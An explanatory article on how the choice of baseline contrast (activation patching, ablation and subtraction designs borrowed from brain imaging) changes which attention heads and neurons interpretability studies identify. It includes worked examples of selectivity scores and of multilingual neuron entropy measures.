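# Choosing the baseline contrast when localizing attention heads and neurons

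## What is a baseline contrast, and why does localization need one?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what neural networks do by studying their internal computations. One of its basic tasks is *localization*, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) define in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* as finding which components of a model are responsible for a particular function. A component is any part that a researcher can study separately, such as an attention head, a layer or a neuron. The function might be handling grammar or recalling which city a landmark is in.

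To localize a function in a model, a researcher compares a *target condition*, a set of inputs that should engage the function, with a *baseline*. The baseline can be a second set of inputs or a value substituted for a component's real activity. The comparison with a single baseline is called a *contrast*. Because localization identifies components by the difference between the target condition and the baseline, changing the baseline can change which components are identified, even when the model and the target inputs stay the same.

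### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At each token's position, the model holds a vector (a long list of numbers) that at first represents only that token. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it.

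Two kinds of component add to the stream. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds to the stream separately. The other kind, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network), works on one position at a time. It expands the stream vector into a longer list of values, passes each through a nonlinear function, and converts the result back to the stream's size. A *neuron* is one of the nonlinear function's output values. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

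*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves "neuron" for these values and uses "unit" for a single number in any other vector. The distinction is easy to miss because some of the best-known selectivity studies of language models concern units in the output of a whole transformer block, not neurons in this sense. *Activation* is the general term for the value or vector that a component produces on a given input.

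At the last layer, the model converts the stream vector into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities.

### Why activity alone cannot show selectivity

Suppose a researcher feeds ten thousand English sentences to a model and one attention head produces a large output on all of them. The head might be responding to grammar, to particular words, to a token's position, or to any text at all. More ordinary sentences would not distinguish these explanations, because every ordinary sentence has grammar, words and positions together.

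An input that lacks one of these properties but keeps the others can separate them. For example, shuffling the words of each sentence destroys most of the grammar but keeps the same words. If the head is just as active on the shuffled text, grammar is not what drives it. If its activity drops, the cause may be the loss of grammar or anything else the shuffling disturbed.

An activation's size is not informative by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation, so a value of 4 is high or low only relative to the same component's activations on other inputs.

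Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give three conditions for calling a neuron a detector for "blue": its activation is large whenever the word is "blue", its activation is close to zero otherwise, and changing its activation by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Text about blue things can establish only the first condition. The second requires a contrast with everything that is not blue. Many neurons fail the second condition because they are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. For example, a neuron that responded to both "blue" and legal citations would pass as a blue detector against any baseline that contained no legal citations.

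### Recording and intervening

Contrasts come in two families. In the first, the researcher only records activations. The simplest version subtracts each component's average activation over the baseline inputs from its average over the target inputs, then ranks components by the difference. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of work as "magnitude analysis". One of its examples is a study by Lai and colleagues, who averaged the activation of MLP neurons over texts in contrasting styles, such as positive and negative, and assigned neurons to a style if their average was markedly higher for it. Language localizers, which compare sentences with scrambled or meaningless text, also belong to this family.

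A single run of the model is enough to record every component's activation on an input. But a component can be very active without affecting the output, for instance because a later layer cancels its contribution. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat magnitude analysis as a first screen, to be followed by stricter tests.

Those tests belong to the second family, in which the researcher replaces a component's activation with another value and measures how the output changes. The replacement value is the baseline. It may be the activation the same component produced on a different input (*activation patching*), or a value that carries no information about the present input, such as zero or an average (*ablation*). Either replacement shows the component's effect on the output, which recording its activation cannot show.

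Each replacement needs its own run, so testing many components takes a lot of compute. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates that testing every head in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, at every position of a 100-token prompt takes about 120,000 runs, some 30,000 times the compute of a gradient-based approximation. Researchers often use a faster method to find candidates and then patch only those.

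### Activation patching, step by step

Patching needs two prompts that differ. In an example from Zhang and Nanda, the *clean prompt* is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the *corrupted prompt* is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The researcher then runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher stores the activations of the components under study.
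2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value stored from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component then runs as usual on the altered value.

If the answer in the third run shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third run for each head shows which heads matter for this pair.

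The usual measure of the shift is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A component that makes all city names more likely raises both logits equally and drops out of the subtraction. Probabilities are a less steady measure. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. To make results comparable between prompts, researchers put the logit difference on a common scale:

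normalized logit difference = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and patching one head brings it to 1.5. The head's score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

The score becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted values are close together, because the denominator is small. For this reason *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, kept only prompt pairs whose clean score exceeded the corrupted score by more than 0.5. A less obvious problem is that a patch can raise the score just by damaging the output. If the damage leaves "Paris" and "Rome" with equal logits, the logit difference is 0, and the head in the example above scores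 0.5 without having restored anything about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

Activations can be patched in either direction. *Denoising* puts clean activations into a corrupted run and shows which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* puts corrupted activations into a clean run and shows which ones the behaviour needs. The two can give different results on the same pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that works only if both A and B supply the right signal. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but noising A breaks it. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising A restores the behaviour, and noising A has no effect because B still supplies the signal. The direction of the patch can therefore make a component look irrelevant, even when the prompts stay the same.

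Patching one component at a time yields a list of components, but many studies aim for a *circuit*, a subset of components and the connections between them that is meant to account for a behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it with baseline values and measure how much of the behaviour survives, which is called the circuit's *faithfulness*. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors with balanced parentheses, takes the replacement values from a corrupted run. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition in circuit localization, uses the same principle and considers a circuit good if replacing the activations outside it barely changes the model's predictions.

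Researchers thus use the baseline twice, first to select the components and then to grade the selection. A high score therefore has a limited meaning, because corrupted activations still carry everything the corrupted prompt shares with the clean one. A circuit can leave out all the components that handle this shared information without lowering its score.

### One prompt, three questions

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the role of the baseline with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations on this prompt reflect many facts at once, including that the text is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence states a location. Ablating a component will hurt the answer if it matters for any of these facts, whereas patching lets the researcher choose which fact to vary.

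Suppose the other prompt is an Italian version, "Il Colosseo è dentro". The landmark and the fact to be recalled stay the same, so patching locates where the model represents the language of the text. If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", the language and sentence form stay the same, and patching locates the components that process the landmark and recall its city. A third contrast compares "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". The language and landmark stay the same, so patching locates the part of the model that determines which attribute of the Colosseum to retrieve. A head that matters a lot in one of these experiments may have no effect in the other two, and all three results would be correct.

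In general, a contrast finds the components that handle the difference between two conditions and misses those that handle what the conditions share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It cannot find components that detect that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country. Their activations are the same in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing, even though the model may depend on them completely. Nanda makes the same point about a well-studied task in which the model must work out whether John or Mary receives a bag. Changing which name repeats reveals nothing about how the model determines that a name should come next, and Nanda says this is "by design". Contrasts of recorded activity also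 miss components that are equally active in both conditions, because their activity subtracts to zero.

The multiple-choice study *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the symbol of the correct answer and one that swaps its content. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the same dependence for whole circuits, where different ways of constructing the corrupted run can yield different circuits from the same model and task.

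In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave models a clean prompt of five example translations followed by a new sentence to translate. They corrupted this prompt in two ways. One version replaced the example translations with correct translations into other languages, which removed the information about the target language but kept the meaning. The other replaced them with random sentences in the right language, which kept the information about the target language but removed the meaning. They then patched each head's average clean activation into the corrupted runs and measured how far the probability of the correct next token recovered.

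In Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, the top 5% of heads under the first corruption and the top 5% under the second had a Jaccard overlap (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.13. Because the lists are equally long, this means fewer than a quarter of the heads on one also appear on the other. That is more than the overlap of about 0.03 expected from two random lists, but a researcher who tried only one corruption would have missed most of the heads that the other identifies. The split also shows up in behaviour. When Lasnier and colleagues set the outputs of the language heads to zero, the models lost the ability to translate into the correct language.

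## What does subtracting a control condition assume?

Subtracting a baseline from recorded activity is much older than language models. Brain-imaging researchers call the method *cognitive subtraction*, and Phillips (2021), in *Experimental Design*, traces it to F. C. Donders, a Dutch physiologist who timed people's reactions. In one task, a person presses a button on seeing a light, and in another, only if the light is green. The extra time in the second task is supposed to be the time it takes to tell the colours apart. Brain-imaging researchers apply the same reasoning to measures of blood flow and oxygen, which change with the activity of nearby neurons.

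Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The target task involves every process in the control task, plus one more.
2. Adding that process leaves the others unchanged.
3. The difference in activity between the tasks therefore belongs to the added process.

Suppose the control task produces activity b in some region and the added process contributes p. The target task then produces b + p, and subtracting the control leaves p. This reasoning is valid, but both of its premises are hard to satisfy.

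### Finding a control that lacks only one process

Elin, Malyutina and colleagues (2022), in *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping*, scanned 18 healthy Russian speakers as they read aloud sentences missing the last word and supplied it. In one control task, participants read aloud a row of identical syllables and said the syllable once more. In the other, they read aloud a row of invented words and repeated any one of them. Both controls involve looking at letters, reading them and speaking, without real words or grammar.

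Elin and colleagues found that subtracting a control of several invented words gave more extensive and more reliable activation than subtracting one repeated syllable. The logic of subtraction implies that the invented words should have left a smaller map, because reading them presumably takes more work than repeating a syllable and so should remove more activity. This result doesn't refute subtraction, since the size of a map also depends on how noisy the measurements are, but it suggests that listing the processes involved in two controls is a poor way to predict what each will remove.

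A control can also contain some of the process it is meant to lack. People often retrieve the name of a word or object without being asked to, so a control that only requires looking at objects may already include some naming. *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* (Price, Moore and Friston, 1997) lists two limitations of subtraction, one of which is the difficulty of finding a baseline that engages everything except the process of interest. Scrambled text plausibly has the same weakness, because a shuffled sentence may still contain an intact phrase such as "old man".

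### Rest as a baseline

Some studies use rest, with no task, as the control. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* says rest is still common in clinical scans, but objects that memory consolidation and internal language processing continue during it, even when it lasts only 3 seconds. Replacing rest with a tone-judgment task changed the map from the same language task.

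Suppose a region's activity during the task is b + p, where b is the activity common to the task and rest, and p is the activity from the process being studied. If rest involves an extra process r that the task interrupts, activity at rest is b + r, and subtracting it from b + p leaves p − r. When r is larger than p, the result is negative, so a region that contributes to the task appears to be deactivated by it.

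Stark and Squire documented this in *When zero is not zero* (2001) by comparing rest with several simple baseline tasks, such as judging whether a digit is odd or even. They studied the medial temporal lobe, including the hippocampal region and the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex, which belong to a system that Squire, Stark and Clark describe as essential for conscious memory of facts and events in *The Medial Temporal Lobe* (2004). The medial temporal lobe was substantially more active during rest than during the baseline tasks. With rest as the baseline, the apparent effects of memory tasks shrank, disappeared or even changed sign, although activity during the memory tasks was the same whichever baseline they subtracted.

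Some researchers have proposed that rest is an absolute baseline for the brain, partly because a consistent set of regions is more active at rest than during many tasks. In *Does the brain have a baseline?*, Morcom and Fletcher dispute this. The same observation can equally count against treating rest as a zero point, since it shows that some regions are active at rest.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare two tasks directly. *Medial temporal lobe activation during encoding and retrieval of novel face-name pairs*, a 2004 imaging study, measured each type of trial against a shared baseline and then compared the types with each other. The shared baseline R drops out, because (A − R) − (B − R) = A − B, and a second analysis with a different baseline gave the same results. However, B is now the baseline and needs the same scrutiny as R. For example, an article from Case Western Reserve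 University describes research suggesting that a region can look more active in the target task because an active control task suppresses it more.

A transformer has no resting state in which mind-wandering could occur, but setting an activation to zero raises a similar question about whether zero means "off".

### Pure insertion

Psychologists use the term *pure insertion* for the assumption that adding a process leaves the others unchanged. In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) argue that the assumption doesn't hold for the way brains implement cognitive processes. They tested it with a *factorial design*, which included every combination of two properties, object recognition and *phonological retrieval* (finding the sound of a name).

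The result concerned the inferotemporal cortex, which responds when people recognize objects. Retrieving a name did not activate this region by itself, but it strongly changed the region's response to objects. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one property depends on whether the other is present. A researcher who subtracted two conditions that differed only in name retrieval would therefore conclude that the region plays a part in naming if both conditions included objects, but that it plays no part if neither did.

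Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, gives a hypothetical case that is closer to the search for language components. Suppose a visual region responds more to words than to strings of made-up letters. A researcher might name it a "word-form area". But the region might instead analyse any string of letters, while other areas, which retrieve the sound of a word, amplify its response when the string is readable. If blocking those other areas made the region respond equally to words and non-words, the label would be wrong, at least in its simple sense, although the region would still be necessary for reading. An attention head could likewise be "selective" for sentences indirectly, through a signal from an earlier layer.

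Biyu He tested a related form of additivity without a factorial design, in work that Discover describes. The brain is always active, and that ongoing activity varies from moment to moment. If a stimulus simply added an independent response to it, the total variance would be the sum of the two variances, so it could never fall below the ongoing level. In the imaging data, the variance did fall below that level after the stimulus, so the response does not simply add to the ongoing activity.

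Additivity does sometimes hold, though. *Timing the Brain* (2005) describes an experiment in which Dehaene asked people to judge whether a digit was above or below five. He varied how the digit was written ("3" or "three"), its distance from five and the hand used to respond. Each change affected a different stage of the task, and their effects on reaction time added up without interacting. Reaction time is a different measure from regional activity, so this result doesn't justify assuming pure insertion in brain imaging. It does show that additivity can be tested if the design includes the necessary combinations of conditions.

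### Conjunction across several contrasts

In *Cognitive Conjunction*, Price and Friston (1997) proposed a remedy that relies less on any single control. A *conjunction* uses at least two pairs of tasks, each with a target task and a control, and keeps only the regions that are more active in the target task of every pair. The tasks in a pair may differ in several ways, but the process of interest must be the only difference that all the pairs share. In their study of phonological retrieval, people named words, objects, letters or colours. The four areas active in every case were the middle of the cerebellum and, on the left side of the brain, the thalamus, the frontal operculum and the rear underside of the temporal lobe.

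Price and Friston argue that conjunction gives the researcher more freedom in choosing baselines, because no single control has to match the target task in everything except the process of interest. They also argue that the method does not depend on pure insertion. That seems right for an interaction that occurs in only one pair, such as an effect of retrieving a name that arises only with objects, because the other pairs would not show it. But an interaction that occurred in every pair would remain, and the conjunction could not distinguish it from the process of interest.

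Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, point out that a conjunction is a logical AND. A test introduced in 1999 compared the weakest effect with what would be expected if none of the effects existed, so a significant result showed only that at least one effect was real. To show that all of them are real, each contrast has to be significant individually.

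A conjunction also discards the regions Friston and colleagues found most interesting, those whose response to one process depends on another. Finding these regions requires a factorial design. Price and colleagues combine the two methods, using the conjunction to find what the task pairs share and the interactions to find what is specific to each.

### A factorial design for text

The same reasoning can apply to text, with real words as one property and grammatical structure as the other. Combining the presence or absence of each property gives four conditions. Non-words are lists of invented words. Scrambled words are real words in a shuffled order. *Jabberwocky*, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, keeps the grammar of a sentence but replaces its content words with invented ones, as in "the dorf blenned the sule". Ordinary sentences have both properties.

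For one component, let b be its average activity on non-words, l the change when the words are real, and g the change when the text is grammatical. Let i be whatever is left over when both are present. The four averages are then:

- non-words: b
- scrambled words: b + l
- jabberwocky: b + g
- sentences: b + l + g + i

Each subtraction leaves something different.

| Contrast | What remains |
| --- | --- |
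| sentences − non-words | l + g + i |
| sentences − scrambled words | g + i |
| sentences − jabberwocky | l + i |
| scrambled words − non-words | l |
| jabberwocky − non-words | g |

A researcher might describe both "sentences − scrambled words" and "jabberwocky − non-words" as the effect of grammar. They agree only if i is zero, and the gap between them is the interaction:

i = (sentences − scrambled words) − (jabberwocky − non-words)
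= sentences − words − jabberwocky + non-words

Substituting the four averages confirms it: (b + l + g + i) − (b + l) − (b + g) + b = i. Pure insertion is the assumption that i = 0. Data from only sentences and one baseline cannot test this assumption, because i cannot be separated from the effect being measured.

Friston and colleagues recommend measuring a process by its *main effect*, its average effect across the levels of the other property. The main effect of grammar here is the average of g + i and g, which is g + i/2. This includes half the interaction, so it is best reported alongside i. A conjunction of the two grammar contrasts requires both g + i and g to be large. It would exclude a component with g = 0 and a large i, which responds to grammar only when the words are real. That could be the component to look for if the aim is to find where a model combines word meanings into the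 meaning of a sentence.

The algebra alone does not show that i corresponds to a mechanism, because any four averages can be written in this form and the size of i depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a component's activity is 1 on non-words, 2 on scrambled words, 3 on jabberwocky and 6 on sentences. Then i = 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. On a log scale, i is 0, because real words double the activity and grammar triples it whether or not the other is present. The estimate of i is also noisier than a single contrast, since it combines four averages instead of two. If all four are independent and equally noisy, measuring i as precisely as a single contrast takes twice as many inputs per condition.

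### Why interactions are likely inside a transformer

Pure insertion may not hold in a transformer, even though each layer adds its output to the residual stream, because the computations that take their input from the stream are not additive. The examples below are inferences from how transformers compute, not measurements of trained models.

In an attention head, the weights on the current and earlier tokens must sum to one, so a process that raises the weight on one token lowers the weight on the others. Suppose a head gives four tokens a weight of 0.25 each. If grammatical structure raises one token's score by 1.1 before the softmax function converts scores to weights, that token's weight rises to about 0.5 and the other three fall to about 0.17 each. Each of those three tokens then contributes about a third less to the head's output, even though nothing about them has changed.

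*Layer normalization* has a broader effect. Most transformers apply this step (or a close variant) to the stream vector before each attention or MLP layer, rescaling the whole vector to a standard size. If the control text produces a vector of length 10, and the added process contributes another of length 10 at right angles to it, the sum has length 14.1. After rescaling, the original part is 71% as large as it would have been without the addition. Every component that depends on the original part therefore receives a weaker input, even if it has nothing to do with the added process.

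A neuron's nonlinear function can create an interaction even when words and grammar have purely additive effects on its input. Suppose the function replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The input is −1 for non-words without grammar, and real words and grammar each raise it by 1. The inputs in the four conditions are then −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. For the input, l and g are both 1 and i is 0. For the output, l and g are both 0 and i is 1, so the neuron looks like a sentence detector, with the same score against all three baselines. Whether it appears to combine words with grammar or just add two separate signals therefore depends on whether the researcher records its output or its input.

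It is much easier to investigate where an interaction comes from in a model than in a brain. For example, a researcher can store the attention weights and normalization scales from the control run and reuse them in the target run, if the two texts have the same number of tokens. If the interaction disappears, it came from the shifts in attention or scale. If it remains, the researcher can next check the neurons' nonlinear functions.

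## How do selectivity scores change when the baseline changes?

To rank thousands of a model's units by their activity on sentences, scrambled words, jabberwocky and non-words, a researcher needs one number per unit, called the *selectivity index* or score. The score depends on the baseline and the formula, and changing either can change which unit ranks first.

Take three invented units with these average activities:

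| Unit | Sentences | Scrambled words | Jabberwocky | Non-words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In terms of the factorial decomposition above, A responds mostly to real words, B mostly to grammar, and C only to the two together.

The simplest score is the raw difference, a − b, where a is the average activity in the target condition and b the average in the baseline. With sentences as the target, the differences are:

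| Unit | Against scrambled words | Against jabberwocky | Against non-words | Smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Unit A ranks first against non-words and jabberwocky, and unit B ranks first against scrambled words. Unit C doesn't rank first against any single baseline, and it ranks last against non-words. But if researchers score each unit by its smallest difference from any baseline, following the logic of a conjunction, C ranks first by a wide margin. Three researchers could therefore name three different "most language-selective" units from the same recordings without making a mistake.

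### Ratios and normalized indices

The raw difference favours units with large activations. Doubling all of a unit's activity doubles its score, even though the pattern across conditions stays the same. Two common scores remove this effect:

ratio = a / b

normalized index = (a − b) / (a + b)

When a and b are positive, the index is 0 if they are equal and approaches 1 as the baseline approaches zero. If r is the ratio, the index equals (r − 1) / (r + 1), so the two scores always rank positive responses in the same order. The indices for the three units are:

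| Unit | Against scrambled words | Against jabberwocky | Against non-words | Smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After normalizing, C ties with B with scrambled words as the baseline, because both units triple their activity, although B's raw difference is 50% larger.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted this index from neuroscience to study image classifiers. In this version, the target is the class of image that activates a unit most on average, and the baseline is the unit's average activity over all the other classes. Averaging over so many classes can hide strong responses to some of them. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) gives an example from AlexNet, an early image classifier. One unit had an index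 of 0.94, so its average activity was about 32 times as high for its preferred class as for the rest. Yet only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to that class. Most images from other classes presumably barely activated the unit, which kept the baseline low despite the exceptions.

The index also doesn't measure how often a unit responds. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a hypothetical unit that responds to ten pictures of cats and to no other pictures, even of cats. Its index is 1, the highest possible score.

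### Heads that detect repeated words

A score that divides by the baseline is very sensitive to small changes in it. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, looked for attention heads that detect whether a word has already appeared. He ran GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, on 100 sentences in which a content word such as "doctor" occurs twice, and on matched sentences without the repetition. Each head's selectivity was its average attention from a repeated word back to the first occurrence, divided by its average attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position.

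Four heads stood out. In their labels, L0H1 means head 1 in layer 0.

| Head | Attention to first occurrence | Baseline attention | Ratio on constructed text | Ratio on natural text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 0.003 | 146 | 49 |
| L0H5 | 0.452 | 0.006 | 74 | 54 |
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 0.009 | 53 | 23 |
| L3H0 | 0.277 | 0.005 | 51 | 15 |

L0H1 and L1H11 attend equally to a repeated word. L0H1's ratio is nearly three times L1H11's only because L0H1's baseline is 0.003 and L1H11's is 0.009. Their raw differences are almost equal (0.475 and 0.469), and their normalized indices are 0.99 and 0.96.

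For the last column, Balogh used 761 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The ratios fell from between 51 and 146 to between 15 and 54, and L0H1 and L0H5 swapped places. Balogh attributes the drop to words such as "the" and "of", which natural text repeats constantly and which dilute the signal because their repetition matters less than that of a content word. That is plausible, but the baseline also changed because the unrepeated words no longer came from matched sentences. If L0H1's baseline attention had risen from 0.003 to 0.010 and nothing else had changed, its ratio would have fallen just as far. A ratio such as 146 therefore depends on the sentences used as well as on the head.

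A high ratio also did not prevent mislabeling. In another test, Balogh fixed the length of the text at 200 tokens, varied how many different tokens it contained, and counted how often each head responded to a token that had not appeared before. L0H1 responded at most 4% of the time. L3H0 responded every time, even with only five different tokens in the earlier text, and so did ordinary heads he tested for comparison. He therefore reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends to earlier text in general. The new label may be a little too simple, because in another experiment L3H0's attention weakened as the new word became less similar to the earlier one. Balogh suggests that the head combines broad attention with some sensitivity to the word's identity.

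### Dividing by variability

None of these scores takes account of how much a unit's activity varies from one input to the next. *Welch's t* does, by dividing the difference by its standard error:

t = (a − b) / √(s_a²/n_a + s_b²/n_b)

Here s_a and s_b are the standard deviations across items in the two conditions, and n_a and n_b are the numbers of items. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, 2024) used this statistic to find language units, and several later studies have used it too.

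Suppose each condition has 240 items, and the standard deviations of A, B and C are 8, 4 and 2 in every condition. Against non-words, Welch's t for A is 8 / √(64/240 + 64/240), or about 11. It is about 19 for B and 22 for C. Welch's t therefore ranks the units C, B, A, the reverse of their order by raw difference, even though the baseline and the data are the same.

With these standard deviations, C also has the highest t against the other two baselines. But the t values for A and B still depend heavily on the baseline. A's falls to 1.4 against scrambled words, and B's falls to 2.7 against jabberwocky.

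The number of items also affects t. When both conditions have n items and the same standard deviation s, t equals (a − b)/s multiplied by √(n/2). Quadrupling the items to 960 would double every t in the example. A's score against scrambled words would rise from 1.4 to 2.7 and become significant by a conventional test, although A itself would not have changed. Researchers can compare scores between studies using (a − b)/s, which does not grow with the number of items. Against non-words, it is 1 for A, 1.75 for B and 2 for C.

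A language model produces essentially the same activation every time it processes the same text, so t has no measurement noise to correct for, unlike with a brain scan. If A's activity varies widely among sentences, A must be responding to something else about them. Selecting units by t therefore favours those that respond to the contrast and to little else. A unit that responds strongly to the contrast can still have a low t if it responds even more strongly to, say, the topic.

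### Negative activations

The examples so far use positive numbers, but real activations can be negative. A coordinate of a transformer block's output can take either sign. GPT-2's neurons apply a nonlinear function (GELU) that turns most negative inputs into small negative outputs, so a neuron's average activation can fall slightly below zero.

Raw differences and Welch's t still work with negative averages, but ratios and normalized indices don't. Suppose a unit averages 2 on sentences and −1 on the baseline. The ratio is −2, and the index is 3/1 = 3, above its normal maximum of 1. Changing the baseline average from −1.9 to −2.1 changes the index from 3.9/0.1 = 39 to 4.1/(−0.1) = −41, which moves the unit from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

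The neurons that researchers most want to find may be especially prone to this problem. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. These neurons usually had clear interpretations, and their inputs to the nonlinear function were usually negative, with rare, very large positive values. On text that lacks whatever the neuron detects, its average output should therefore be close to zero, so a score that divides by that average can change greatly when the baseline changes slightly.

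One remedy is to take absolute values first. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) does this before computing Welch's t between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But taking absolute values changes the question from whether a unit's activity is higher to whether it is further from zero. Four invented patterns show the consequences:

| Activity on sentences | Activity on baseline | Signed difference | Difference in absolute values |
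| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| −5 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| 3 | −3 | 6 | 0 |
| half 4, half −4 | half 1, half −1 | 0 | 3 |

The unit in the second row would rank last by signed score and joint first by absolute score. The unit in the third row separates the conditions perfectly, but its absolute score is zero. The last unit has the same average in both conditions and scores well only because its activity varies more on sentences. Using absolute values makes sense if the researcher wants units that are strongly driven in either direction, but it also requires zero to be a meaningful reference point for the unit.

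### Comparing many languages at once

Studies of multilingual models often have no single baseline, because each language serves as part of the baseline for the others. For this purpose Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced *language activation probability entropy*. For a given neuron, let p_k be the fraction of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero. Dividing each p_k by the sum over all the languages gives shares q_k that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these shares:

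H = −Σ q_k log q_k

H is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language and reaches its maximum if the neuron is equally active in all of them, so low scores indicate specificity.

The score depends on which languages are in the comparison. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Chinese tokens, 60% of Japanese tokens, and no tokens in any other language. In a comparison of Chinese, English and French, H is 0, and the neuron looks perfectly specific to Chinese. Adding Japanese gives two shares of 0.5 and raises H to log 2, or about 0.69.

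This case is realistic. Tang and colleagues compared seven languages in LLaMA-2 and found that about a quarter of the neurons specific to Chinese or Japanese belonged to both. They left Japanese out of their comparison for BLOOM because that model had not been trained on it. Using a different score, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 93.3% of the neurons it associates with Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B also belong to at least one other language, most often Japanese alone. Without Japanese in the comparison, many of these neurons would presumably have counted as purely Chinese.

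Languages also differ in their writing systems, so a neuron that seems specific to a language may respond to its script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote text from languages such as Hindi in the Latin alphabet and computed the entropy scores again. The neurons selected for the original and rewritten text typically had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3. Shuffling the words had much less effect, and in languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the overlap often exceeded 0.7. A "Hindi neuron" selected this way is therefore likely to depend more on Hindi script than on word order.

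Converting probabilities to shares discards how active a neuron is overall. A neuron active on 0.1% of Chinese tokens and on nothing else has H = 0, the same as one active on 90% of them. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a minimum activation probability, set at the 95th percentile of all the probabilities. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar threshold to exclude inactive neurons whose entropy is trivially low.

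A more serious limitation is that the entropy score counts only activations above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* instead compares the full distribution of a neuron's activations in each language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy score selected 61 English neurons. Replacing their activations with their averages on other languages raised the model's prediction error on English text by only 0.004. The distribution-based score selected 188 English neurons, and the same intervention raised the error by 1.47. About 70% of those 188 neurons had a negative average activation on English. Changing the activations of randomly chosen neurons by a similar amount had almost no effect, so the size of the intervention does not explain the larger increase.

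Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 model, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. They speculated that English needs fewer specialized neurons because it dominates the training data. Their score may instead have missed neurons whose activity drops on English text.

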